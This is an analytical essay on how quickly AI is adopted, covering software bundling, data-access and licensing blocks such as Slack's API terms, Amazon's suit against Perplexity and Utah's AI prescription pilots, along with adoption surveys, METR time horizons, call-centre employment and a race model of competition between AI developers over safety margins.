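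The immediate loss is small, because the worker already has most of the benefit. A larger loss could follow if the entrant needed those sales to develop a product that would have saved 20 hours, or if the employer concluded that AI could save only four hours a month and stopped looking for better tools.

Workplace chat offers a precedent. Microsoft began including Teams in many Office subscriptions in 2017. By late 2019 it reported 20 million daily Teams users, while Slack, which had launched three years before Teams, had 12 million. Slack complained to the European Commission about the bundling in 2020, and Salesforce bought it the next year. Bundling almost certainly brought chat to many offices sooner. It also weakened Slack, but nobody knows what Slack would have built if it had stayed independent.

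Electrification is the usual example of shallow adoption. As O'Reilly recounts from David's work, factories at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the same shafts and belts, and productivity barely changed. The gains came only once factories changed their layout and gave each machine its own motor. A Copilot user who writes the same emails in less time resembles a factory that had only replaced its steam engine.

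But the example doesn't show that replacing the steam engine with a large electric motor delayed the new factory layout. A factory that had kept its steam engine would have been no closer to that layout, and it would have had no electricians. The motor caused a delay only if owners who bought one rearranged their factories later than they would have without it. To settle the same question for AI, researchers could follow similar companies with and without a bundled assistant and see which reorganised their work first, but six-month trials are too short for that.

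Programming provides the clearest evidence against a long delay. GitHub put its Copilot on sale in June 2022, inside the editors that programmers already used, and Microsoft had strong advantages in selling it. Many programmers still moved to newer tools that could carry out whole tasks. By the end of 2025, two of these, Cursor and Anthropic's Claude Code, each had annualised revenue of about $1 billion. GitHub responded by adding its own agents.

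A weak AI feature bundled with existing software is most likely to delay the adoption of better tools in general office work, because the employer usually chooses the software and neither the employer nor the workers can easily tell how much better another tool's meeting summaries, for example, would be. Programmers, by contrast, can often try a new tool without asking anybody and see within minutes whether it fixes a bug that another could not.

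## Blocking AI through data access, licences and law

When a company bundles an AI feature with its software, its customers still get AI. An incumbent can instead try to deny an AI supplier something it needs, such as data, access to a website or legal permission to do the work. Companies do this by changing their terms of use or by suing. Professions usually rely on rules that reserve certain work for licensed people.

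### Lobbying against earlier technologies

The broadest historical evidence on blocking is about lobbying. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2006) examines how 20 technologies spread in 23 industrial countries between 1788 and 2001. Comin and Hobijn had no direct measure of lobbying, so they inferred its effect from a model of when it should succeed.

In the model, producers of the old technology pay legislators to pass a regulation that raises the cost of the new one. Buyers still choose the new technology at once if

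d ≥ (1 + t)^α

Here d is the new technology's productivity relative to the old one's, and t is the proportion by which the regulation raises the new technology's cost. The parameter α, between 0 and 1, measures how much output grows as a firm uses more of the technology. If the regulation doubles the cost (t = 1) and α is 0.5, a new technology that is at least 41% more productive still spreads.

Lobbying can delay only technologies that are moderately better than the ones they replace. Producers of the older technology also need profits large enough to pay for the lobbying, which they are unlikely to have if many small firms compete. Legislators are cheaper to persuade where courts are weak or voters cannot remove them.

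If the model is right, weak courts and undemocratic government should most hinder technologies that have a close predecessor, as the telephone did in the telegraph. The telegraph itself had no close predecessor, since it cut the time to send a page from New York to Chicago from ten days to five minutes.

The data fitted this prediction. For example, military rule was associated with about 63% less use of technologies that had a close predecessor, relative to its effect on other technologies, although military governments account for only about 2% of the data. Comin and Hobijn concluded that lobbying explains about half of the variation in how far such technologies had spread, after allowing for differences between technologies and periods.

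That figure is probably too high. Adding the lobbying terms to the regression raised the share of variation it explained from only 23% to 24%. The estimates also measure the gap between technologies with close predecessors and those without, and part of that gap comes from the second group. An extra point on the democracy scale widened the gap by 0.13 but raised the use of technologies with close predecessors by only 0.02.

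China's railways are an example of a successful block. Boat owners, and officials who profited from shipping rice by canal, opposed the railways, and their opposition led to refused permits and blown-up bridges. By the end of the nineteenth century China had 829 kilometres of track. Spain, a much smaller country, had reached that length 45 years earlier. Spain had no navigable rivers and so no river trade to defend. But China differed from Spain in many other ways, and its officials also feared foreign control of the railways.

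### Slack's messages

A company that owns a platform can block a rival without persuading any government. AI office search tools usually fetch a company's documents and messages through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program request data from another. Glean, a start-up, connects to about 100 services through APIs, according to Computerworld's *Salesforce changes Slack API terms to block bulk data access for LLMs*. Glean copies the material into an index so that one question can search all of it.

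In May 2025 Salesforce changed the terms for Slack, its workplace chat service. National Law Review's *Salesforce Locks Down Slack Data* (2025) reports that the new terms bar outside programs from exporting messages in bulk, keeping lasting copies or indexes of them, or using them in large language models. Glean complained that its customers could no longer add Slack messages to their own search index, according to Techzine's *Salesforce restricts access to Slack data for AI use*.

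Salesforce said it was strengthening safeguards for customer data. A copy held elsewhere does create risk, since it may survive after the original is deleted. But Glean's customers had already accepted that risk, and Salesforce sells AI products that compete with Glean's. *Slack API Terms Update Restricts Data Exports and LLM Usage* (Allen, 2025) describes the change as a move towards Salesforce's own AI as well as towards better security.

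The block is only partial. In October 2025, Slack announced the limited release of a Real-Time Search API, which lets outside programs search messages in response to a user's question rather than store copies of them (Slack, 2025). Outside AI can still use some Slack data, but Slack decides which suppliers get access and on what terms.

Customers could also get around the block by switching to another chat service, though they would have to move years of conversations and persuade colleagues to follow. A law could make switching easier. Utah's Digital Choice Act of 2026 requires social media platforms to let users take their data to a competitor, but it does not cover workplace chat. An AI agent might also avoid the API by reading messages on the user's screen, much as Perplexity's shopping assistant reads Amazon's website.

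### Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes Comet, a browser with an assistant that can shop for its user. According to a court's description quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), the assistant takes screenshots of the browser, sends them from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, and receives instructions on how to move around Amazon's site.

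Before Perplexity released Comet, Amazon told the company that it would not allow such tools in its store. According to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026), Perplexity declined to use a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal law against unauthorised access to computers, and a similar Californian law.

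On 9 March 2026 a district judge ordered Perplexity to stay out of the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. Digital Commerce 360 (2026) reports that the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, suspended the order on 16 March, the day before it would have taken effect.

On 4 August the Ninth Circuit overturned the order. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents* explains that the court held Amazon was unlikely to win because the user accesses Amazon's computers, with the help of Perplexity's tool. The institute had filed a brief supporting that outcome. After nine months of litigation, Amazon had therefore failed to keep the assistant out of its store.

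The case is not over, and Retail Insight Network reports that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it. An agent that ran entirely on its supplier's servers and logged in with a stored password might fare worse in court, since the user's computer would be less involved. Amazon may also find a technical way to detect the assistant, and the ruling does not require it to make its site easy for agents to use.

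Amazon has its own AI products to protect. It introduced the shopping assistant Rufus in 2024, and in 2025 it began testing a feature that buys goods for customers from other shops' websites. It also sells advertisements that an outside agent could ignore. Amazon has a legitimate interest in security too, because an agent that misreads a page could order the wrong goods or expose a customer's account.

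### Prescriptions in Utah

In medicine, AI suppliers need legal authority. Even if a model chooses a suitable drug, a pharmacist normally needs a prescription from a licensed professional to dispense it. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the office and the agency that regulates the profession can together relax a state rule for one company for up to 12 months, then extend the exception twice by 12 months each time.

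In October 2026 Nolla Health began using such an exception to let an AI issue new acne prescriptions. Prices start at $4.99 a month, according to Bruce (2026) in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*. The AI assesses a face scan and the patient's questionnaire answers, then chooses from a short list of topical treatments. It cannot treat children, pregnant women or people with severe acne.

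Doctors check fewer of the prescriptions as the pilot advances. The table is based on the company's plan, as ABC News described it in *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026).

| Stage | Patients | Routine checks by doctors | Checks per 100 prescriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two doctors approve each prescription in advance | 200 |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One doctor reviews each case afterwards | 100 |
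| 3 | Later patients | A doctor reviews a 10% sample each month | 10 |

To move to the next stage, Nolla needs written approval from the state, 95% agreement between the AI and doctors, and no serious adverse events. These conditions are useful but cannot rule out rare harms. Even if none of 500 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 170.

The pilot still requires a licensed doctor's name on every prescription, but it lets one doctor's licence cover many more patients. The company also remains responsible for mistakes. Its contract with the state, Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), forbids it to disclaim liability for harm that the AI's output causes.

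Federal law could still stop the pilot. The law professor Sara Gerke points out in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) that a state cannot waive federal requirements. If the app counts as a medical device, it may need approval from the Food and Drug Administration.

### The medical board's objections

Doctors in Utah had tried to stop an earlier pilot, in which the company Doctronic uses AI to renew existing prescriptions. On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked for its immediate suspension. They wrote that "AI or other financial motivations" must not override the duty to protect patients.

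The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) argued that the pilot was safe because a doctor still approved every renewal. The board's role is only advisory, so it could not insist.

The state's argument supports the first phase of the pilot but has little bearing on later ones. Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* states that the office had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, but doctors were still checking every request. The office also had no robust evidence yet of benefits to patients.

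The board failed to stop the pilot, but it now has a working group that comments on new proposals. The state has also tightened Doctronic's terms. Before it can ask for lighter review, the company must now fill 250 prescriptions in each group of drugs, rather than 250 in total. The state also removed two drugs from the list. It is unclear how much the board's pressure contributed to these changes.

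### Protecting income and protecting patients

Doctors' organisations want rules that would keep AI under doctors' supervision. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies under which AI should be "an assistive tool—not an autonomous decision-maker" (AMA, *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*). The policies also call for regulations requiring doctors to lead any use of AI in health care (Pierce, *AI Coverage Decisions Need Physician Review, New AMA Policies Assert*).

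Such rules would protect doctors' income, because a patient who pays $4.99 a month for an app may not pay for an appointment. They could also protect patients from a system that misses a dangerous drug interaction. In Comin and Hobijn's model, many small producers would struggle to pay for lobbying, but doctors can share the cost through a professional association.

The income motive probably varies among doctors. A dermatologist with a long waiting list may lose little if an app takes the simple acne cases, but a clinic that earns most of its money from short online appointments could lose a lot. If both object equally, income probably doesn't fully explain their objections.

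Public Citizen, a consumer group with no medical income to protect, has raised similar concerns. It warned in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become "episodic rather than continuous". Supporters of autonomous AI have interests too. Nolla and Doctronic would gain customers, and Cicero, a policy group in Texas, has already drafted a model law for an autonomous AI provider, according to a resolution put to the American Medical Association.

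A self-interested argument can still be correct, so the rule has to be judged by its effects. That means comparing the harm from AI prescriptions with the harm from the care patients would otherwise get, which for some is no care. Nolla's claim that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its recommendations is only indirect evidence. A doctor who sees the AI's choice first may be more inclined to approve it, and agreement does not show that the treatment worked.

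### Whose AI people use

Blocking one supplier may change whose AI people use without much reducing how many people use AI. Suppose Slack's terms keep 1,000 offices from using an outside search tool for two years. If 850 of them use Salesforce's AI instead and 150 go without, the block reduces AI use by 300 office-years. Counting all 1,000 offices as going without AI would give 2,000 office-years, nearly seven times the actual reduction.

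Who supplies the AI can still matter to users. An independent shopping agent can send a customer to whichever shop is cheapest, while Amazon has less reason to build an assistant that sends customers elsewhere. If Amazon wins its case, people may start using AI for shopping just as early but save less money with it.

Licensing rules can cause a longer delay because they apply to every supplier. If a state bans AI from prescribing without a doctor's approval, patients cannot turn to a competitor's AI instead. An Illinois law, reprinted by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board, takes this approach to therapy. Its stated aim is to protect people from unqualified providers, including unregulated AI.

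Even if a doctor must approve every prescription, doctors can use AI themselves, and patients can ask a chatbot about treatments that need no prescription. The rule mainly delays the saving in doctors' time. In Nolla's pilot, routine checks fall by 95% between the first stage and the third, and making the requirement permanent would prevent most of that saving.

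## How much delay to expect in AI deployment

Licensing delays the start of some uses of AI, but most office work needs no licence. For that work, the delay depends on how soon organisations change the way they work once a good enough model is available. Some well-informed people expect this to take decades, while others expect it to take a few years.

### Decades or years

The best-known case for a long delay is *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. A better model has little economic effect until someone builds a useful product on it, people learn to use the product, and organisations rearrange their work around it. Faster invention does not speed up all of these steps. For example, a hospital has to watch a diagnostic system work on real patients before relying on it, and building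 the system faster does not shorten this testing.

Narayanan's slides on *AI as Normal Technology* divide diffusion into two stages, with programming as the example. In early adoption, individuals use an AI code editor to make simple apps. In adaptation, software changes more fundamentally, for instance through extreme personalisation.

This position does not require AI to improve slowly. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who had moved towards their view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood that view. Rapid progress since then therefore does not refute it.

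In February 2026, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2026), they and their coauthors proposed measuring the reliability of AI agents separately from accuracy, because reliability lags behind. An employer can easily work around an agent that always fails on handwritten invoices, but if the agent fails on a random tenth of all invoices, someone has to check every one.

The case for a short delay is that AI improves unusually fast and can do some of the work of adopting it. An agent can connect a new system to an old database, move the files and write the training manual. GitHub's cheap rewrite of its own software suggests that these switching costs are falling. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's researchers now use coding agents throughout the day, often several at once, and that their daily work has changed substantially within the year.

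OpenAI's researchers are not typical AI users, since they build the technology and know its faults. Their use of agents grew faster than other OpenAI teams' use, even though those teams presumably had access to much the same models. The type of work seems to affect the delay in adoption even within a company that sells AI.

The two positions predict different gaps between what AI can do and what organisations rely on it to do. On the slow view, the gap stays wide for many years, especially where mistakes have serious consequences. This view would be hard to defend if ordinary insurers, hospitals and government offices reorganised their main operations around AI within two or three years of a model becoming good enough.

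On the fast view, the gap narrows with each generation of models. It would be evidence against that view if models kept improving at their present rate until 2030 while the share of working time people spend using AI levelled off at 10% or 15%. But that share could also level off if agents replaced people entirely, reducing the hours people work, so a fair test would also have to count the work agents do alone.

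### How fast AI is improving

The most widely cited measure of AI's progress is the "time horizon", which METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks.

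A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold in a year. If value grew that fast, then under the simple model of delay, a new technology would close an eightfold gap in 11 months. But an AI model with twice the time horizon is not necessarily worth twice as much.

Suppose an office spends 60% of its hours on tasks that take up to an hour, 30% on tasks of one to eight hours, and 10% on longer ones. When a model's horizon grows from one hour to eight, the share of work within it rises from 60% to 90%. The next three doublings, to 64 hours, can add at most ten percentage points. But if one long task is the only reason to keep a person on the job, the first model that can do it may be worth much more than all its predecessors.

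The value also depends on how much checking the work needs. Suppose a task takes a person H hours, a model succeeds with probability p, and checking the result takes C hours. If the model fails, the person does the task by hand. On average, using the model saves

pH − C

hours, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than C/H. The table shows the average saving on a four-hour task, assuming that the checker catches every mistake.

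| Model's chance of success | Hours saved if checking takes 15 minutes | Hours saved if checking takes 2.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| 80% | 2.95 | 0.7 |
| 95% | 3.55 | 1.3 |

A programmer can often check a model's work in minutes by running automated tests, but a lawyer may have to reread the whole contract. The same model can therefore save the programmer nearly two hours while adding half an hour to the lawyer's work.

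METR's chart also covers only programming and AI research, as The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) points out, and does not measure how many jobs AI can displace. Models do worse where success is hard to define. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff found none useful. Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards open-ended tasks and was not surprised that models fell short on them.

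#### From benchmarks to real work

Data from AI companies give some idea of how far real work trails the benchmark. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They pass 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks for inference (running a trained model). If a 46% success rate means a horizon of about three hours, that is a ninth of METR's 27 hours. With the horizon doubling every 3.6 months, real work would be about 11 months behind.

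Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, finds a larger gap at a success rate of 80%. Benchmark-based estimates of the task length agents can handle are 33 times what OpenAI's agents manage in the company's own work, and 41 times Google's figure. Those gaps equal 18 or 19 months of progress at METR's rate. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal figure grew much more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, which would mean the lag is getting longer.

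These comparisons are rough because researchers choose which tasks to give an agent. OpenAI reported in September that its researchers were giving agents increasingly complex work. If a better agent is given harder tasks, its success rate can improve little even while it does much more for its users.

Uncertainty about METR's own measurements matters less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human completion times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At that pace, a 2.3-fold error shifts the date when a model reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

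AI progress may also accelerate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Most of the speed-up probably came from AI doing AI research. Faster progress means models become good enough for a job sooner, but it does little to shorten a hospital's trial or a company's reorganisation.

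### Any use and heavy use

Surveys give different adoption rates depending on what counts as use. In late 2025 about 10% of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The bureau then changed its question to cover any business function, and the figure rose to about 17%. In the European Union, Eurostat found that 20% of firms with at least ten employees used AI in 2025. The rate was 17% among firms with 10 to 49 employees and 55% among those with 250 or more.

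Large firms seem to be ahead, but surveys that count a firm as a user if any of its teams uses AI exaggerate their lead. Suppose each ten-person team in every firm has an independent 5% chance of using AI. A firm with one team then has a 5% chance of counting as a user, while a firm with 50 teams has a 92% chance, even though its staff are no more likely to use AI.

Surveys of workers help separate occasional use from heavy use. In the third quarter of 2025, 45% of American employees told Gallup that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 23% used it a few times a week and 10% used it daily. Developers' data show a similar spread among paying customers. OpenAI reported in December 2025 that the most active 5% of workers using its business products sent six times as many messages as the typical user.

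The share of working hours spent using generative AI is a better measure of intensity. Economists writing for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis estimated that this share rose among American workers from 4.1% in November 2024 to 5.7% in August 2025. At that rate it doubles about every 19 months, roughly a fifth as fast as METR's time horizon grows.

If the same growth continued, AI use would reach half of all working hours around the middle of 2030. This projection is weak because it rests on only two observations. Growth usually slows as the most willing users run out, though better agents could speed it up. Still, the projected adoption is much slower than the benchmark trend would suggest and much faster than the spread of electric motors through American factories, which took four decades.

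### Why older firms lose more at first

Official adoption figures usually break firms down by size rather than age, but age may affect the cost of reorganising more than size does. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses Census Bureau data on American manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. Firms that adopted AI became less productive at first, and the losses were larger in older firms. Early adopters that survived went on to grow faster. Economists call this pattern of initial losses followed by gains a J-curve.

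About a third of the older firms' losses came from abandoning structured management practices, such as setting production targets and tracking performance. The firms seem to have dropped these practices as they changed their production around AI. A better model might not prevent this, because managers would still have to decide which old routines to keep.

A firm that expects a larger initial loss from adopting AI has good reason to wait. Suppose AI cuts a young firm's productivity by 5% for two years and then raises it by 10%. The firm recovers its losses by the end of the third year. If an older firm loses 15% for two years before making the same gain, it recovers by the end of the fifth. Keeping its management practices might reduce the loss to 10% and let it recover a year sooner.

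These results predate ChatGPT and concern industrial uses such as machine vision, which inspects products with cameras. A factory that installs such a system has to change its production line, whereas an office can try a chatbot in an afternoon. The losses are therefore a poor guide to the effects of trying a chatbot, but a better guide to the effects of reorganising a firm's main operations around AI.

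Firms might also hold back because they do not know what others are doing. An experiment tested this by telling some Italian firms how widely similar firms had adopted new technologies. This increased their plans to adopt robots but barely changed their plans for AI. One possible reason is that a competitor's robot is good evidence that robots are profitable in that kind of factory, while a competitor that "uses AI" may only have bought a few chatbot subscriptions. Publicity about adoption will probably do little to speed up the spread of AI unless it also includes the effects on costs and quality.

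### Call centres

Call centres should be among the first workplaces to change, because much of the work is routine conversation and companies already record how long each call takes. Global call centre employment is 5.3% below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Employment fell from a year earlier in only the last eight of the 70 quarters since 2009, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

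In middle-income countries, call-centre employment grew in step with other office and administrative jobs until ChatGPT appeared, then stalled or fell while other office work kept growing. AI is a plausible cause. A general slump would have affected both kinds of work, but better self-service websites could also have reduced calls without affecting other office jobs.

By contrast, employment grew in the Philippines, one of the world's main centres for this work. Its contact centres and related business services added about 60,000 workers in 2025, an increase of about 3.7%, and reached 1.68 million, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). *AI remains helpful to contact centers* (Ayeng, 2026) attributes the same total to an industry association, which has an interest in presenting AI as good for its members.

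#### Adaptation, demand or lag

Philippine firms could be growing because they have adapted. The Straits Times cites a study in which AI assistance let support workers resolve 15% more issues an hour, with the largest gains among the least experienced. *AI Pushes Philippine BPO Industry Beyond Hourly Billing* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that outsourcing firms are moving away from charging by the hour, which gives them more to gain from AI, as fixed fees do for law firms. *The Philippine Paradox* (Ammachchi, 2026) reports that service export earnings are still rising while job growth slows, as would be expected if each worker were producing more.

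Growing demand could have the same effect on employment. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune (2026) that AI may make labour easier to trade between countries by reducing language barriers. An earlier study found that automatic translation on eBay increased international exports by 17.5%. If AI helps a worker in Manila serve customers in more countries, an employer may hire more people there and fewer at home.

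The third possibility is that the jobs survive because AI has not yet replaced much of the work. The sociologist Benjamin Shestakofsky suggested to Fortune that AI may not be good enough yet. For example, the Swedish payments company Klarna said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 support agents, but in 2025 it began recruiting people again after its chief executive conceded that quality had suffered.

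A simple calculation suggests that lag is an important part of the explanation. If every Philippine centre had obtained the full 15% productivity gain in 2025, the amount of work would have had to rise by 19% for employment to grow by 3.7%. That is a lot for one year in a large, established industry. More likely, many centres did not get the full gain that year, and demand grew more modestly.

Part of the Philippine growth may also be work that moved from other countries. The global decline began in high-income countries, where companies may have replaced staff with AI, moved the work abroad, or both. Researchers cannot separate these causes using employment totals, so they would need the number of enquiries and the number each worker resolved, by country. A sharp rise in enquiries resolved per worker would mean AI is changing the work, and little change in either figure would mean it has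 hardly begun to.

Lower targets for future jobs are also weak evidence of an AI shock. The Philippine outsourcing industry cut its best-case target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to 2.14 million. The old target required employment to grow by 9.6% a year, far above its recent rate, so the cut partly corrected an unrealistic plan. Proposed American restrictions on offshore call centres could also reduce hiring.

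### Which forecasts were too low

Forecasters who underestimated AI's capabilities did not necessarily underestimate its diffusion as much. *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The table sorts some of these forecasts by subject. Superforecasters are people with an excellent record of predicting world events.

| Subject | Forecast | Result |
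|---|---|---|
| Capability: score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Capability: METR's time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Revenue: OpenAI and Anthropic, annualised | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Use: share of work tasks that AI assists | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
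| Wider effects: output and employment | No large effect yet (most forecasters) | No large effect yet |

The largest forecasting errors were about AI's capabilities. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Forecasts of AI use were also too low, but by less than two percentage points.

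Even for capability, forecasts have not always been too low. In January, Cotra predicted that the best model's time horizon at 50% success would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March it was already about 12 hours, and Cotra thought the forecast was much too low (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). METR's November figure of up to 27 hours is close to the original prediction, although METR measured it on harder tasks.

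Revenue is an ambiguous measure of diffusion because a few heavy users can account for much of it. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers' coding-agent bills reach $23,000 a day. That would pay for about 767 monthly subscriptions to Microsoft's office assistant at $30 each. Revenue could therefore double because programmers use far more AI, even if most offices change very little.

Todd's review is therefore strong evidence against forecasts that assume slow technical progress, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect a long delay between advances in AI capability and economic change. Output and employment figures don't yet contradict them, but don't favour them over the fast view either, because few people on either side expected large effects by 2026.

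### Where delays will be short and where they will be long

The likely delay varies more by type of work than by model. The table estimates how long most organisations will take to rely on AI for each type of work after a model becomes good enough to do it. These estimates are rough judgements based on the evidence above.

| Type of work | Main reason for the speed | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | Tests give quick feedback, and workers can often choose their own tools | 1–2 years |
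| Routine customer support | Results are easy to count, but failures annoy customers | 2–5 years |
| General office work | AI arrives in existing software, but quality is hard to judge | 4–10 years |
| Work that requires a licensed person's approval | The law has to change as well as the organisation | 5–20 years |

In programming, the delay will be longer for software that controls aircraft or medical equipment, because a company must produce evidence that the software is safe before releasing it.

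In customer support, the delay should be shortest for questions with a standard answer, such as where a parcel is. It will be longer for disputes and emergencies, because one bad answer can cost a company more than automation saves on hundreds of calls. Outsourcing firms that still bill by the hour will probably move more slowly than those paid for each resolved enquiry.

In general office work, there will probably be a short delay before light use and a long one before reorganisation. Many workers already have access to AI through bundled assistants. Deciding which meetings, approvals and jobs are no longer needed is slower, and McElheran and colleagues' results suggest that old firms may do this badly at first.

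Where the law requires a professional's approval, the estimate is for AI that works alone, not AI that assists the professional. The range is wide because of politics as much as technology, since a state can waive its rule within months, as Utah did, or keep it for a generation.

Competition from new firms could shorten any of these delays, because a new firm has no old routines to replace. But it starts with few customers. A new firm that has 1% of a market and doubles its share every year takes between five and six years to reach half the market. An established firm that already has half could reach as many customers sooner, even if it needed three or four years to reorganise. New firms are therefore most likely to determine how quickly AI is deployed where established firms cannot reorganise within about five years, or where customers can switch so easily that a new firm's share much more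 than doubles each year.

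## Competition between AI developers and the margin for safety

A law firm or a hospital can take years to reorganise around AI, but a company that develops AI may have only months to respond to a rival's better model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are incumbents that threaten one another, so they may rush their responses and leave less margin for safety.

A rival's release could reduce a developer's margin for safety in several steps. The developer cuts its prices or releases its next model earlier. An earlier launch leaves less time to test the model and build safeguards against whatever the tests find. Outsiders, such as the engineers who maintain a bank's software, then have less time to prepare for what the model can do. But one step doesn't necessarily lead to the next. For instance, a company can launch earlier by moving staff from other projects, without cutting its testing.

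### From a rival's release to an earlier launch

The evidence for the first step is good. In May 2024 the Chinese company Alibaba cut the price of one of its models by 97%, and Baidu made two models free a few hours later. In January 2025, after the Chinese start-up DeepSeek released a model close to OpenAI's best, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "pull up some releases", a rare public acknowledgement by someone who sets launch dates that a rival had changed them.

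Internal alarms are harder to interpret. Google's managers reportedly declared a "code red" in December 2022, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. Altman declared one at OpenAI three years later, about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 about ten days after the alarm. The timing suggests a hurried response, but a model takes months to train, so OpenAI must have started GPT-5.2 well before the alarm. An executive said that the alarm had helped but had not set the release date. Altman also postponed work on advertising and other products, which could have saved time without reducing testing.

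There is less evidence about testing time. The Decoder mentions reports from April 2025 that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. According to the Financial Times, testers had about six months with GPT-4 but only days with some later models. One tester said that testers found some of GPT-4's dangerous capabilities only after two months of testing.

These accounts come from people involved in the testing, not from company records. OpenAI had also moved towards automated tests, backed by in-depth reviews. A computer can run thousands of checks in a day, so a shorter testing period does not necessarily mean fewer tests, although automation is a poor substitute for an expert who spends weeks looking for a new way to misuse a model. The reports also do not tie the shorter testing periods to any particular rival. A company that releases small upgrades every few months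 would probably spend less time testing each one even without competitors.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, worked out how much care developers would take if each wanted to be first to build a very powerful AI. In their model, n teams compete. Each has a capability, c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

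score = c − s

The team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, so the chance of disaster depends only on how careful the winning team is.

The value of μ determines how far a less capable team can catch up by taking fewer precautions. If μ is 1, the least capable team can draw level with the most capable one by taking no precautions while the other takes every precaution. If μ is 10, the same difference in precautions closes only a tenth of the gap in capability.

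A team's own success is worth 1 to it, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's success is worth 1 − e. The "enmity", e, is 0 if the team does not care who wins and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose μ and e are both 1, and two teams, neither knowing anyone's capability, have each chosen a safety level of 0.8. If one of them drops to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. Winning is worth 0.8 more than losing, so this raises its expected payoff by 0.008. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases a disaster is now one percentage point more likely, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The cut is worthwhile, and the other team reasons the same way. They keep cutting until safety reaches 0.5, where the gain and the loss are both 0.005.

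In general the teams stop when se/μ equals 1/n, which gives

s = μ/(en), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, each expects only a one-in-five chance of winning, so it gives less weight to the consequences of winning carelessly. Safety falls to 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 80%.

A team that knows only its own capability takes more care if it is strong, because it can do so and still have a good chance of winning. If every team's capability is public, the strongest team always wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity, e. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader takes only 0.3 of the possible precautions. The table gives the chance of disaster when μ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas.

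| What each team knows | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 | Five teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

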